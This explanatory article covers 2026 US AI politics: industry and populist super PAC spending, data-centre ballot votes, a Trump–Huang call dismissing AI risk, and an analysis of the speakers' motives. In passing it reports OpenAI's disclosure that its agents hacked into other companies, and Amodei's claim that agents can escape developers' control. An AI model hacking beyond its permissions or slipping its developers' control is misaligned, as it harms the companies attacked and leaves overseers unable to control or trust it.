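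The networks then became more cautious. A week before the general election, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to its contested races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure was about $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

The results are weak evidence of whether AI money or AI policy wins elections, because Democrats did extremely well everywhere, gaining more than 40 seats in the House. The populist groups' record of 11 wins from 11 attempts counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, since both groups opposed him, and nine of their ten targets were Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of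 the AI industry supported them.

The votes on data centres are better evidence, because the ballot questions had no party labels next to them. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis showing that Democrats also ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races.

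Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, even though 56 per cent of voters in the exit poll considered it a major issue. A voter can hold that view and still choose her usual party. He nevertheless expects the new Congress to pass tough safety standards and compulsory testing, and thinks strict liability or data-centre moratoria may be possible. Any such law would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

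### Trump and Huang reject a slowdown

The day before Sanders and Bannon met, President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. Trump also called the warnings about AI a hoax.

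Trump suggested that the people behind the warnings about AI had political motives, or that China might be involved, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports. China's government also dismissed the calls to pace AI development, which makes its involvement hard to believe. And the warnings cannot all be a hoax, since OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies. That incident was a real failure of control, though it does not establish that AI will take over the world.

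The president also argued that data centres make people and states wealthy, and called them "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Huang promised that "every industry, every company, every state, every people" would win. Neither explained how the wealth would reach workers who own no shares and whose employers are automating their jobs.

Huang was more careful than Trump about the risks. He called predictions that AI could end the world unscientific, but he praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over its pace. He said that companies should slow down if they feel they are out of control, and that people do not have to choose between fast innovation and safety. His position leaves each company to decide whether to slow down, while Amodei argues that competition prevents companies from doing so alone.

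### Who profits from each argument?

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain from winning it. An essay on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), whose title means roughly "Five men put on an 'AI doomsday' play", goes through the leading figures on both sides:

- Amodei called for a slowdown shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and a reputation for safety might raise their price.
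- Altman's company lost $38.5 billion in 2025, and safety is a respectable reason to postpone its own share sale.
- Musk's AI models were behind the leaders, so a slowdown would help him catch up.
- Huang sells the chips that companies would need fewer of if they slowed down. Nvidia's shares fell by 3.4 per cent on the day of Trump's call.
- Trump faced elections in which voters blamed data centres for higher electricity bills.

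The investors who fund Leading the Future also have a stake, because their firm owns shares in AI start-ups that strict rules could hurt. Huang has suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity creates demand for companies that sell protection. Critics of safety rules make a similar charge when they speak of regulatory capture.

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not the speaker profits from it. The Huxiu essay is therefore not justified in concluding that the debate is entirely about interests and has nothing to do with humanity's future. Huang was right that hospitals still need radiologists, despite predictions that AI would replace them, and he would be right even if he had said so only to sell chips. Amodei's claim that AI agents can escape their developers' control can also be checked, regardless of its effect on Anthropic's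 share price.

Motives are also easy to invent. A critic can call it marketing if Anthropic calls for a slowdown and greed if it keeps quiet. Since the critic can find a selfish motive either way, the accusation is not evidence of whether the company was sincere. OpenAI's motives are hard to infer from its interests, because its chief executive endorsed pacing while its president was funding the campaign against strict rules.

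Motives matter when outsiders have to take someone's word. If an AI company reports that its unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, or perfectly safe, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. People have good reason to ask what the company gains from the answer. They can also reasonably give more weight to those who speak against their own interests, such as a researcher who gives up a highly paid job to criticise his employer, though he could still be mistaken about the risk.
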